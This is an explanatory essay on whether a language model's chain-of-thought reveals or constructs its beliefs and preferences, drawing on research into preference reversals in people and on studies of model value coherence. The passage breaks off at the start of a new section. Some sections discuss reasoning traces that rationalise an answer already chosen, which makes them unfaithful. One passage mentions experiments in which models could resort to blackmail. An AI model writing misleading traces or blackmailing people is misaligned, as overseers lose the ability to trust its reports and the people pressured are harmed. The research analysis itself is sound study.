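# Does chain-of-thought reveal a model's beliefs or make them? What research on constructed preferences, self-perception and choice blindness suggests

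## What would it mean for reasoning to reveal a belief rather than make one?

Chain-of-thought is text, also called a reasoning trace, in which a language model reasons step by step before its final answer. Models that write traces do better on many math and science problems, and because the traces are in ordinary language, people also read them to find out what a model believes or prefers, and why. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% rest a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace truly reflects how the model got its answer. Psychologists have reason to be wary of that assumption, since their experiments suggest that people often form a judgment only when someone asks for it, and then explain it wrongly.

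Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace its ageing school buses this year or run them for two more years and spend the money elsewhere. The question has no textbook answer. Someone asks a model what the town should do, without allowing it to reason first, and it answers "replace". Asked the same question with reasoning switched on, the same model writes a page about the budget and answers "keep". Which answer is what the model believes?

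Real models do switch like this, though not often on the questions researchers have tried. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and then on, and compared the majority verdict over three samples in each setting. The verdict flipped on 1% of scenarios for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and on 9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Some of these flips are probably noise, because even within a single setting, a model's three samples disagreed on as many as 7 of the 100 scenarios.

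### How a model gets to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context at any moment consists of the instructions, the question, and whatever the model has written so far. A forward pass processes the context once and produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A sampling step then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the next pass begins. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more likely tokens. At zero, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, the sampling step always picks the most likely token. Above zero, two runs on the same question can diverge at any token and end in different answers.

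The model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so two runs on the same question can differ only in their text. If an experimenter pastes a trace into the context token for token, the model is in effectively the same state as if it had written the trace itself. Each token can depend only on the tokens before it. Madur's prompt asked for a verdict first and a few sentences of reasoning afterwards, so with reasoning off, those sentences could not have produced the verdict.

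With reasoning on, a model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, which lets it do work that doesn't fit into one pass. But the amount of reasoning varies widely between models. In Madur's comparison, Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. At first, users got reasoning traces by asking for them. Developers now train models to write them, mainly by two methods. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that a program verified as correct. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the traces of a larger one. Neither method's basic training signal depends on whether the trace is a true account of where the answer came from.

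### Four accounts of a reasoning trace

On the retrieval account, the trace expresses an answer the model had already stored and adds nothing to it. A model asked for the capital of Australia may write two sentences about Sydney being the larger city, but its state after reading the question already favours Canberra.

On the computation account, the model uses the trace to work out an answer that the facts determine but that it did not yet have, as in long multiplication. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced the reasoning steps of OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, with random ones. Its accuracy fell from 0.816 to 0.040 at multiplication but only from 0.998 to 0.994 at addition, so the steps made almost no difference to addition.

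Construction is different because the model has no settled answer before it reasons and no fact determines one, so the trace settles it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview a job candidate. They kept eight prompts on which the decision varied from run to run, with an average of 46.3% in favour of an interview. When a trace described the candidate as overqualified, a refusal became more likely, although the résumé was the same every time. Because they chose these prompts for their variability, their results show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

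Rationalisation is post-hoc reasoning that a model writes to fit an answer it has, in effect, already chosen. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a pure case, in which a model's training prompts included the correct answer and a request for plausible reasoning to go with it. Every step of such reasoning may be valid. Rationalisation differs from retrieval in that the trace gives reasons that played no part in the choice.

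One answer can have more than one source. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, trained models to associate particular questions with a wrong answer, then inserted a cue for a different wrong answer into the reasoning trace. Some final answers matched the trained association and others matched the cue. Answers in mathematics and logic were harder to change by either method than answers in other fields. The four accounts are therefore better understood as describing influences on a particular answer than types of model.

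The accounts do make different predictions about three tests.

| Account | Can an experimenter read the answer before the reasoning? | Does replacing the trace change the answer? | Does the answer survive rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Computation | No better than a guess | Yes | Yes, if the steps are sound |
| Construction | At most a weak lean | Yes | Often not |
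| Rationalisation | Yes | Hardly | Only while whatever picked the answer stays in place |

An experimenter can get the early reading by asking the model for a direct answer or by using a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit the first two rows of the table. On a test of mostly recall questions, the final answer could be read near the start of the trace. On graduate-level science problems, the readings began around chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

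As an example of the last cell of the table, suppose a model picks option B because a remark in the prompt favours B, and then writes a paragraph on B's merits without mentioning the remark. The model should still pick B if we reword the question and keep the remark, but its answer should change if we delete the remark.

### A reasoned answer is an average over traces

A model with reasoning on could write any of an enormous number of traces, and its chance of giving a particular answer is an average over all of them. Write q for the question, r for a trace and a for an answer:

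$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

The probability that a model gives answer *a* after reasoning is a sum over every trace it could write. Each term is the chance that the model writes that trace multiplied by the chance that it then gives *a*. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a training method on this sum in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. They note that it differs from the probability of the same answer when the model writes no trace.

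Here is the bus question with invented numbers. Let A be "replace the buses". Suppose 60% of traces are mostly about cost, and after such a trace the model gives A with probability 0.2. The other 40% are mostly about safety, and after those it gives A with probability 0.95. Then

$$P(A \mid q) = 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.12 + 0.38 = 0.50$$

Suppose also that the model answers A, new buses, with probability 0.70 when asked directly. It then leans towards new buses when it answers directly, but is equally likely to choose either option when asked to reason first. Someone who reads only one trace would see a model that looks either fairly set against new buses or almost certain of them, and would miss both of these results. A direct answer and an answer after reasoning are two readouts, meaning procedures for finding out what a model believes or prefers, and the arithmetic gives no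 reason to treat either as the real one.

If the model were only retrieving a stored answer, the probability of A would be 0.70 after every trace, so the sum would also be 0.70. If the model constructs its answer as it reasons, the result is easy to change without changing the facts. For example, if mentioning the children in the first line of the question raised the share of safety traces from 40% to 70%, the probability of A would become 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.73.

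Nobody can add up every trace a real model could produce, so researchers sample. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method of drawing many traces and keeping the most common final answer, which raised accuracy on reasoning tasks. On the bus question, it would return whichever side was more common in the sample. With small samples, that result can flip by chance. Even if A had probability 0.70 both with and without reasoning, a best-of-three vote from each condition would disagree about 34% of the time. This is a reason for caution about any flip rate based on three samples, including Madur's.

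### Why an experimenter has to replace the trace

Suppose a researcher collects traces and finds that 95% of those about safety end in A, compared with 20% of those about cost. The figures could be exactly the same whether the safety reasoning produced the A's or had no effect on the answer.

The same correlation can appear when no trace influences any answer. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, the model answers 100 different questions of the same kind as the bus question. Before it writes a word, it has settled on A for 50 of them and on B for the other 50. It then writes a trace to suit each answer. For the A questions, it writes 38 traces about safety and 12 about cost. For the B questions, it writes 2 about safety and 48 about cost. In total, 38 of the 40 safety traces end in A (95%), compared with 12 of the 60 cost traces (20%).

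Fu and colleagues call this structure a common cause, in which the question fixes the answer and also shapes the trace. They contrast it with a causal chain, which runs from the question through the trace to the answer. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can take questions on which the model wrote about cost, replace those traces with ones about safety, and let the model finish. The share of A answers should climb from 20% towards 95% if the traces make the answers, and stay at 20% if the model had settled its answers beforehand.

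Getting the same answer with and without reasoning is also weak evidence that the reasoning is post hoc, though some researchers have treated it as a sign that it probably is. A model can guess the correct answer and then reach the same answer by working it out. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that matches came mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was strong. Where that belief was weak, the reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful, meaning that it did not reflect what produced the answer.

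The same difficulty arises when researchers look inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal features active in five models when they answered directly and when they answered after reasoning. The overlap was generally high. They then deleted the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median fall by only 8% over the baseline. Overlap is also a correlation, and the researchers had to intervene on the features to find out whether it mattered to the answer.

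Replacing traces can also mislead, by overstating or understating how much a trace affects the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept every correct step of a worked maths problem and changed only the final sentence to state a wrong answer. The models mostly gave the wrong answer. A large effect from a swapped trace may therefore mean only that the model copied the last line. An edit can also have too little effect because it doesn't fit where the experimenter put it. In scenarios where models could resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences into a trace changed behaviour only slightly, while sentences to the same effect that the model generated at that point changed it much more. A model may also have a second route to the same answer, which, as Barez and colleagues point out, can take over when someone removes a step. This makes a null result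 hard to interpret. The most informative replacement is probably a trace that the model could plausibly have written and that stops before stating the answer.

Another useful test is to replace the trace with meaningless text. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which filler tokens, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had otherwise failed. If dots help as much as sentences, the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the content of the sentences.

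### Questions with a correct answer and questions of preference

If a model gives one answer to 37 × 48 directly and another after reasoning, anyone can check both against the correct product, 1,776. Zhou and colleagues rely on this kind of check when they define a set of correct answers for each question and train the model to give one of them. The bus question has no such set, and neither do Madur's moral scenarios, so the analysis of those scenarios can use only agreement within and between models. If a model answers 0.70 directly and 0.50 after reasoning, we have no outside fact to tell us whether the reasoning corrected a hasty answer or settled a question that had been unsettled until then.

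This limits what the tests can show. On a factual question, accuracy helps distinguish computation from construction. On a question of preference, both accounts predict that the answer will be hard to read in advance and will change with the trace, so rewording is the main test left. Madur included ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, and every model gave matching verdicts on nine or all ten of them, with reasoning on or off. This is some evidence against construction, at least for those scenarios. But with only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Many of the benchmark's scenarios also come from well-known moral philosophy that was almost certainly in the models' training data, so we can't infer much from these stable verdicts about questions like the school bus one.

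The boundary also doesn't fall neatly between facts and preferences. If a user tells the model that the town wants the fewest injuries per dollar and supplies the accident figures, the bus question becomes a calculation. A model with stable priorities of its own could do the same calculation without instructions. Its preference would then be hard to read in advance but would stay the same when the question was reworded, which is the pattern for computation. Conversely, forecasts concern facts but may be constructed in the way preferences can be. Next year's election will have a winner, but nobody can look the winner up today, and the probability a model gives may depend on which considerations its trace happened to reach first.

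## Are preferences retrieved or built when someone asks for them?

Economic theory traditionally assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. If so, people should prefer the same option whichever of two equivalent ways we ask. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, calls this procedure invariance and compares it to weighing two objects. If one outweighs the other on a pan balance, it should also be heavier when we weigh each separately on a sliding scale. Psychologists found that people's preferences often fail this test, and researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models.

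### The bet people choose and the bet they price higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets on which choosing and pricing might disagree. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost exactly the same:

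$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95 \qquad 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

In the first of three experiments, 173 students looked at pairs like this one and picked the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They had picked the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the riskier one. When they had picked the riskier bet, they asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the riskier bet every time they had picked the safer one.

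Carelessness can't explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled students who each had one true ordering and sometimes misreported it. In the version that best fit the data, both kinds of reversal should have been equally common, but one made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preference as strongly when they went on to reverse it as when they didn't.

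No money changed hands in that experiment, so the third one used real payoffs. Fourteen students chose and priced each bet three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and eleven of them still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had three times chosen a bet with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. His final price was 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the trader could start again. The experimenters interviewed eleven students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this "money pump", and two insisted that their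 original answers were how they really felt.

A reversal doesn't by itself prove that choices and prices measure different things, because the person's preferences might simply run in a circle. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet S to the riskier bet R, but prices S at $4 and R at $6. If each price is worth exactly as much to her as the bet, then

$$\$4 \sim S \succ R \sim \$6 \succ \$4$$

where ∼ means "is worth the same as" and ≻ means "is better than". She would have to prefer $4 to itself. Either her preferences are circular or at least one of her prices is not what the bet is worth to her in a choice. Slovic describes how he, Tversky and Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by also offering a sum of cash between the two prices, say $5. If she takes $5 over the riskier bet, she has overpriced that bet by the standard of her own choices. Only 10% of the reversals turned out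 to be circular. The other 90% broke procedure invariance, mostly because people had overpriced the riskier bet. But Slovic is careful to add that "overpriced" doesn't mean that the choice was the true preference and the price a mistake. The same caution applies to a model whose direct answer differs from its reasoned one.

### Why choosing and pricing come apart

One explanation is scale compatibility, which means that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, but probabilities are not. Someone pricing the riskier bet probably starts from $16 and adjusts downwards, but not far enough. This predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money, and Slovic reports that the rate fell from 41% to 24% when experimenters offered prizes such as a week of free films or a dinner for two. It also predicts reversals when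 there is no risk. Offered $1,600 in 18 months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, yet 75% put a higher price on the later one.

Prominence is the tendency to give the most important feature more weight when choosing between options than when adjusting one to match another. In one study, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the problem with one number missing and filled in whatever would make the two programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic thinks this is partly because "it saves more lives" is an easy choice to defend. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) offers a different explanation, in which the main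 feature counts for more whenever the task is to tell options apart rather than to make them equal.

According to query theory, people make a decision by answering questions such as "why have it now?" and "why wait?" one at a time. The first question usually gets the fuller answer, because answering it interferes with remembering material for the second. *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) studied people deciding whether to delay a gift certificate or receive it early. How much they valued having it sooner depended on which decision they faced. This asymmetry appeared when participants listed reasons in the order that came naturally to each decision, but disappeared when they listed the same kinds of reasons in the reverse order.

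This mechanism probably carries over most directly to chain-of-thought, because a reasoning trace also has to take up one consideration before another. A model doesn't forget the second consideration the way a person might, but a trace that opens with cost may still be more likely to stay on cost.

### A stock of considerations instead of an attitude

The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of opinion surveys. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it in a discussion of the human ratings that developers use to train models. On Zaller's account, people hold many conflicting considerations about a political issue, and they answer an interviewer from the few that happen to come to mind. If asked again, they may draw on a different few and give a different answer.

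Suppose a resident of the town with the ageing school buses has ten relevant considerations in mind, six for new buses and four against. She draws three at random and answers with the majority. She will favour new buses two-thirds of the time, and if someone asks her twice, her answers will disagree 44% of the time. Now suppose the question mentions children, which always brings to mind one of the six considerations for new buses, a safety one, and she draws the other two at random. She will favour new buses 83% of the time, although the ten considerations have not changed.

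In this example, the considerations are stored but the opinion isn't. The average over traces in the previous section has the same form. So a model could retrieve every consideration in its trace from what it learned in training and still construct the preference, because its answer depends on which considerations it wrote down.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that people can be consistent about values that started out arbitrary, so consistency alone does not show that a preference was stored. In six experiments, people first considered an irrelevant number, sometimes taken from their own social security number. This "anchor" influenced what they would pay for familiar products or how they valued simple experiences, yet they still gave higher values to more or better goods.

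For instance, to use invented prices, a buyer who has seen a low number might value an ordinary bottle of wine at $10 and a better one at $15, while a buyer who has seen a high number might say $30 and $45. Each seems to have a settled taste in wine, and only comparing them would show how much the anchor mattered. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2005), by the same three researchers, reported cases where people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

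### The case for preferences that people discover

Many economists resisted this work. According to Slovic, David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the research on reversals as it applied to economics. They designed their experiments around thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency.

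Plott's later discovered preference hypothesis (1996) explains those markets well. He argued that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, so a one-off laboratory question is a poor measurement. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson made a related argument in 2008. He accepted that people construct many preferences, but held that they also have inherent ones, such as a disposition to like a product they haven't yet come across, which experience with the product then brings out. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets for average payoff, which made the choices close. We would expect a change of procedure to matter most for close choices, and presumably hardly anyone would reverse between a good bet and a terrible one.

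The market results have another explanation. A trader who loses money whenever her answers conflict will learn to make them agree, whether or not she had a consistent preference to begin with. To tell discovery from construction, an experimenter would need to start people from different anchors and see whether practice brings them to the same values. Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a good did not reduce the anchor's influence, and that market forces did not necessarily reduce it either. This is evidence against Plott's view for the goods they studied. Slovic limits his claim to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those about jobs, surgery or the environment, so it is compatible with people having stored tastes in food or music.

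### Asking models in different formats

Researchers often compare a model's stated preferences, the values it ranks highest when asked in the abstract, with its revealed preferences, the values it favours in concrete situations. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 models. To measure stated preferences, they presented pairs of values from a list of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas, each with two actions that favour different values. They measured agreement between the two rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

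When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between their answers to the two varied a great deal from model to model. It rose markedly when models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But when those answers were available for the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

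We would expect the rise if a model has a few firm priorities and many weak ones, and answers almost at random when forced to choose between the weak ones. The fall is harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues ranked values using only the decisive answers, so if a model answered "depends" to most dilemmas, its ranking rested on the few choices that remained. A correlation near zero may then mean only that there were too few choices to produce a reliable ranking.

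These formats also lack the equivalence that Slovic's definition requires. An answer of "it depends" gives information that a forced choice would hide, and a model that gives it when allowed is not being inconsistent. The format still matters for general claims about models. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had a smaller gap between stated and revealed preferences, but only in the format that offered the extra options for abstract questions alone. The other two formats showed no reliable relationship.

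Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's stated ranking of 16 values into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring its choices into line with the ranking, and it consistently made the match worse for Anthropic's Claude models. A written ranking apparently could not easily override whatever produced the choices.

### One hundred ladders

The best-known case for stored values in models is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gave models forced choices between pairs of outcomes. It found that a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score, described the choices well. The choices were also largely transitive (a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C), and coherence increased with model scale.

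Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They wanted to know whether a model's preferences would extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

To test this, they took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a "ladder" for each. The original outcome is the fourth of seven rungs. The three below it get progressively worse in one respect, and the three above it get progressively better. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the rungs were in the right order, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed every check.

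Each rung then went up against 30 fixed comparison statements, with 20 trials for each pair, ten in each order of presentation. The share of trials in which the model picks the rung is its win rate. For one ladder and one comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall on the way up:

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity. With 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements, each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the percentage that pass. The test is severe, since a curve that otherwise climbs steadily fails if it drops from 0.50 to 0.45 at one rung, a difference of one trial in twenty. They therefore also tested statistically whether the choices showed a reliable trend along the ladder. They ran both tests on six models with reasoning off and on.

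| Model | Curves that never fall: off → on | Curves with a reliable trend: off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

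Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models. The gains were large in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and small in Opus and Nemotron, while GLM-4.5's score fell by almost nine points. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the larger Standard model without it. Larger models were not always more coherent, since Mini scored higher than Standard with or without reasoning. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale, although Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

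The right-hand column shows the opposite change, with fewer curves having a reliable trend in all six models when the model reasoned. A perfectly flat curve passes the monotonicity test because its win rate never falls. If reasoning makes a model pick the same comparison statement on every trial at all seven rungs, the curve is a row of zeros and still passes. Such a curve is little evidence of whether the model is sensitive to the improvements, though it isn't irrational, since some outcomes remain much better than others however much we improve the worse one. The mean curves for Opus, which had the highest score, were notably flat.

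Noise further complicates the comparison. If a model's choices had nothing to do with the rungs and its seven win rates were random and all different, the chance of their falling into ascending order would be 1 in 5,040. Even a modest reduction in noise could therefore raise the score of a model whose curves were already mostly rising. The curves were mostly rising across all 16 configurations that Ajayi and colleagues tested, with the best-fitting curve that never falls accounting for about 93% of the variation in win rates. This suggests that Mazeika and colleagues were roughly right about the overall shape of the preferences, and that the failures are mostly local. The reasoning condition also used a different prompt, which told the model to take its time, so the prompt may account for part of the difference.

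### Does greater coherence mean better access to stored values?

Ajayi and colleagues lean towards the view that these models had coherent values all along and that reasoning helped express them. They compared the gains from reasoning across categories of outcome and found the largest where models were already fairly coherent. For outcomes about life and species, average monotonicity was 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. For personal freedom, it hardly changed, from 38% to 39%. They argue that if reasoning built coherence, it should have helped most where coherence was most lacking. They think reasoning draws attention to structure that was already there.

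I don't think — the argument

 rests on very few ladders — that this follows. The life and species category contains four ladders and personal freedom contains three, and the averages with and without reasoning come from different sets of models. Between the GPT-5.4 models, the pattern is closer to the reverse, since Nano had the lowest score to begin with and gained the most. By the same logic, that would be evidence for construction. The premise is doubtful as well. A model that works out its preferences on the spot should find it easiest to be consistent where one consideration dominates and hardest where several conflict, so construction also predicts small gains on personal freedom.

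A better argument for stored structure is that when Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two rungs of the same ladder, GPT-5.4 Standard picked the better rung 99% of the time without any reasoning. So it had the information it needed to order the rungs, but it still gave inconsistent answers when it compared them with outside statements. Reasoning may have helped it use that information. But knowing that a small debt is better than a large one is different from having a settled view of how much debt is worth accepting for cleaner rivers. The wine buyers also agreed about which bottle was better, even though their prices were invented.

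In fact, a model could pass the ladder test while constructing its preference afresh in every trace. Suppose we write a ladder for the bus question in which the new buses get steadily safer at the same price, and compare each rung with a new library. After a trace about safety, the model picks the buses with probability 0.6 on the bottom rung, 0.8 in the middle and 1.0 at the top. After a trace about cost, the probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If 40% of traces are about safety, the overall win rates are

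$$0.24, \quad 0.38, \quad 0.52$$

Now reword the question so that 70% of traces are about safety. The win rates become

$$0.42, \quad 0.59, \quad 0.76$$

Both curves rise throughout, so both pass the test of strict monotonicity, even though on the middle rung the model usually picks the library under the first wording and the buses under the second. An average of rising curves also rises, whatever the mixture, as long as the mixture stays the same from rung to rung. The test therefore can't distinguish a model with one stored preference from a model that makes up a sensible one each time. It can only detect preferences that fail to rise with the improvements, or a mixture that shifts as the wording of the rungs changes.

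An experimenter could learn more by borrowing the design of Ariely and colleagues. The experimenter would give the model different irrelevant openings, let it reason, and compare the heights of the curves as well as their slopes. The curves should coincide if the model is retrieving a stored trade-off, but they may be equally smooth and sit at different heights if it is building one.

### Coherent choices in a single token

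If models needed a trace to arrive at coherent preferences, their direct answers should be a mess. On financial risk they aren't. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios described only by their expected return and their volatility. The models did no reasoning and answered with a single token, A or B. For open models, the researchers could read the score, or logit, that the model gave each label before sampling. At temperature 1, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

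$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{u_A - u_B}$$

Economists use the same formula to describe people's choices, but they have to infer the scores from behaviour. Here the researchers could observe the scores directly.

Every model was averse to risk and always favoured a portfolio with a better return and less risk. Transitivity ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for several others. The models answered without a reasoning trace, so they can't have built their preferences in one. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. So training can store this kind of preference in a model's parameters, and the model can use it to answer directly.

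In some of the same tests, however, several models strongly favoured one label even when both options were the same portfolio. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps. If label A leads label B by 2.0 in one order and trails by 1.0 after the portfolios swap places, position accounts for 0.5 of the original lead and the portfolio for 1.5. The high transitivity scores are for choices corrected this way.

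In every model, adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the first two changed the odds between those two at least somewhat, though it should not have. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the instability shows mainly in close calls. Lichtenstein and Slovic found something similar with bets of nearly equal value. Portfolio choice is a narrow domain, with two numbers for each option, and a model's preferences about school buses might be much less orderly.

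### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found less order in models' answers to a wider range of questions. They repeatedly asked seven open models to compare pairs of jokes, pairs of people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

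If a model has a single preference ordering with some noise, its choices can be inconsistent only in limited ways. If it picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. The models broke this rule more than a single noisy ordering could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

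A model that switches between several preference orderings can make circular choices even if each ordering is consistent. Suppose it follows A ≻ B ≻ C a third of the time, B ≻ C ≻ A a third of the time, and C ≻ A ≻ B the rest. It will then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Voting theorists have known about this effect for centuries. Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed up to five orderings. In most cases it predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

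This is close to Zaller's picture, in which different considerations win on different occasions. But a mixture of orderings doesn't necessarily reflect a mixture of values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where there is a right answer, took the equivalent of nearly five orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference of outlook. One ordering was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, though the jokes took about three. Chawla and colleagues present the orderings as a description of behaviour and make no claim about mechanism. They suggest comparing the orderings with the topics of the models' reasoning traces, which would show whether each ordering goes with a particular line of thought.

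### When an answer is not a preference at all

Construction is only one reason why answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues, discussing human raters, distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes and measurement artefacts. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and replies only because the task requires it. A measurement artefact comes from how the question is asked, such as the order of the options. A constructed preference lies between these and a settled preference because it responds to real considerations but depends on which ones are salient.

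How to treat inconsistent ratings depends on what causes the inconsistency. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come up, Ghafouri and colleagues think it reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. If the 75% comes from A being listed first, it should be corrected or thrown out. If the rater has no view, averaging their answers won't reveal one. In one of their analyses, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Since developers train models on ratings like these, some apparent model preferences may have originated in answers from raters who had no view.

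Their categories are meant for people, but they also help classify the results for models. Choosing label A when both portfolios are identical is an artefact, and Buchanan and Foster could subtract it. Many of the "depends" answers in Mahajan and colleagues' experiment could be non-attitudes that a forced choice would have made look like preferences, although some are surely sensible responses to an underspecified dilemma. A shift caused by a plainly worse third option is harder to classify. It could be an artefact of a longer menu, or it could be the kind of construction Slovic describes, in which the context changes which features stand out.

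Repeating the question won't distinguish these cases by itself. At temperature zero, a model with no preference may still give the same answer every time because one label always has a slightly higher score, whereas a person with a non-attitude would be more likely to waver. For models, it is more useful to swap the options, reword the question and add irrelevant material, with reasoning off and then on. If the answer after reasoning follows the position of the options, the trace makes a position effect look like a preference. If the answer changes with the considerations the wording raises, the model is probably constructing its preference.

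The hardest case to classify would be a model that reasons its way to the same answer however we ask. It might be retrieving a stored preference, or building the same preference each time from stable considerations. The difference hardly matters for predicting the model's next answer, but it does matter for interpreting the reasoning trace. An experimenter would have to replace the trace to tell the two apart.

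## Does giving reasons before answering change the answer?

In chain-of-thought, a model gives its reasons before its answer. Psychologists tried this order on people long before language models existed, by asking them to write down why they liked or disliked something before judging it.

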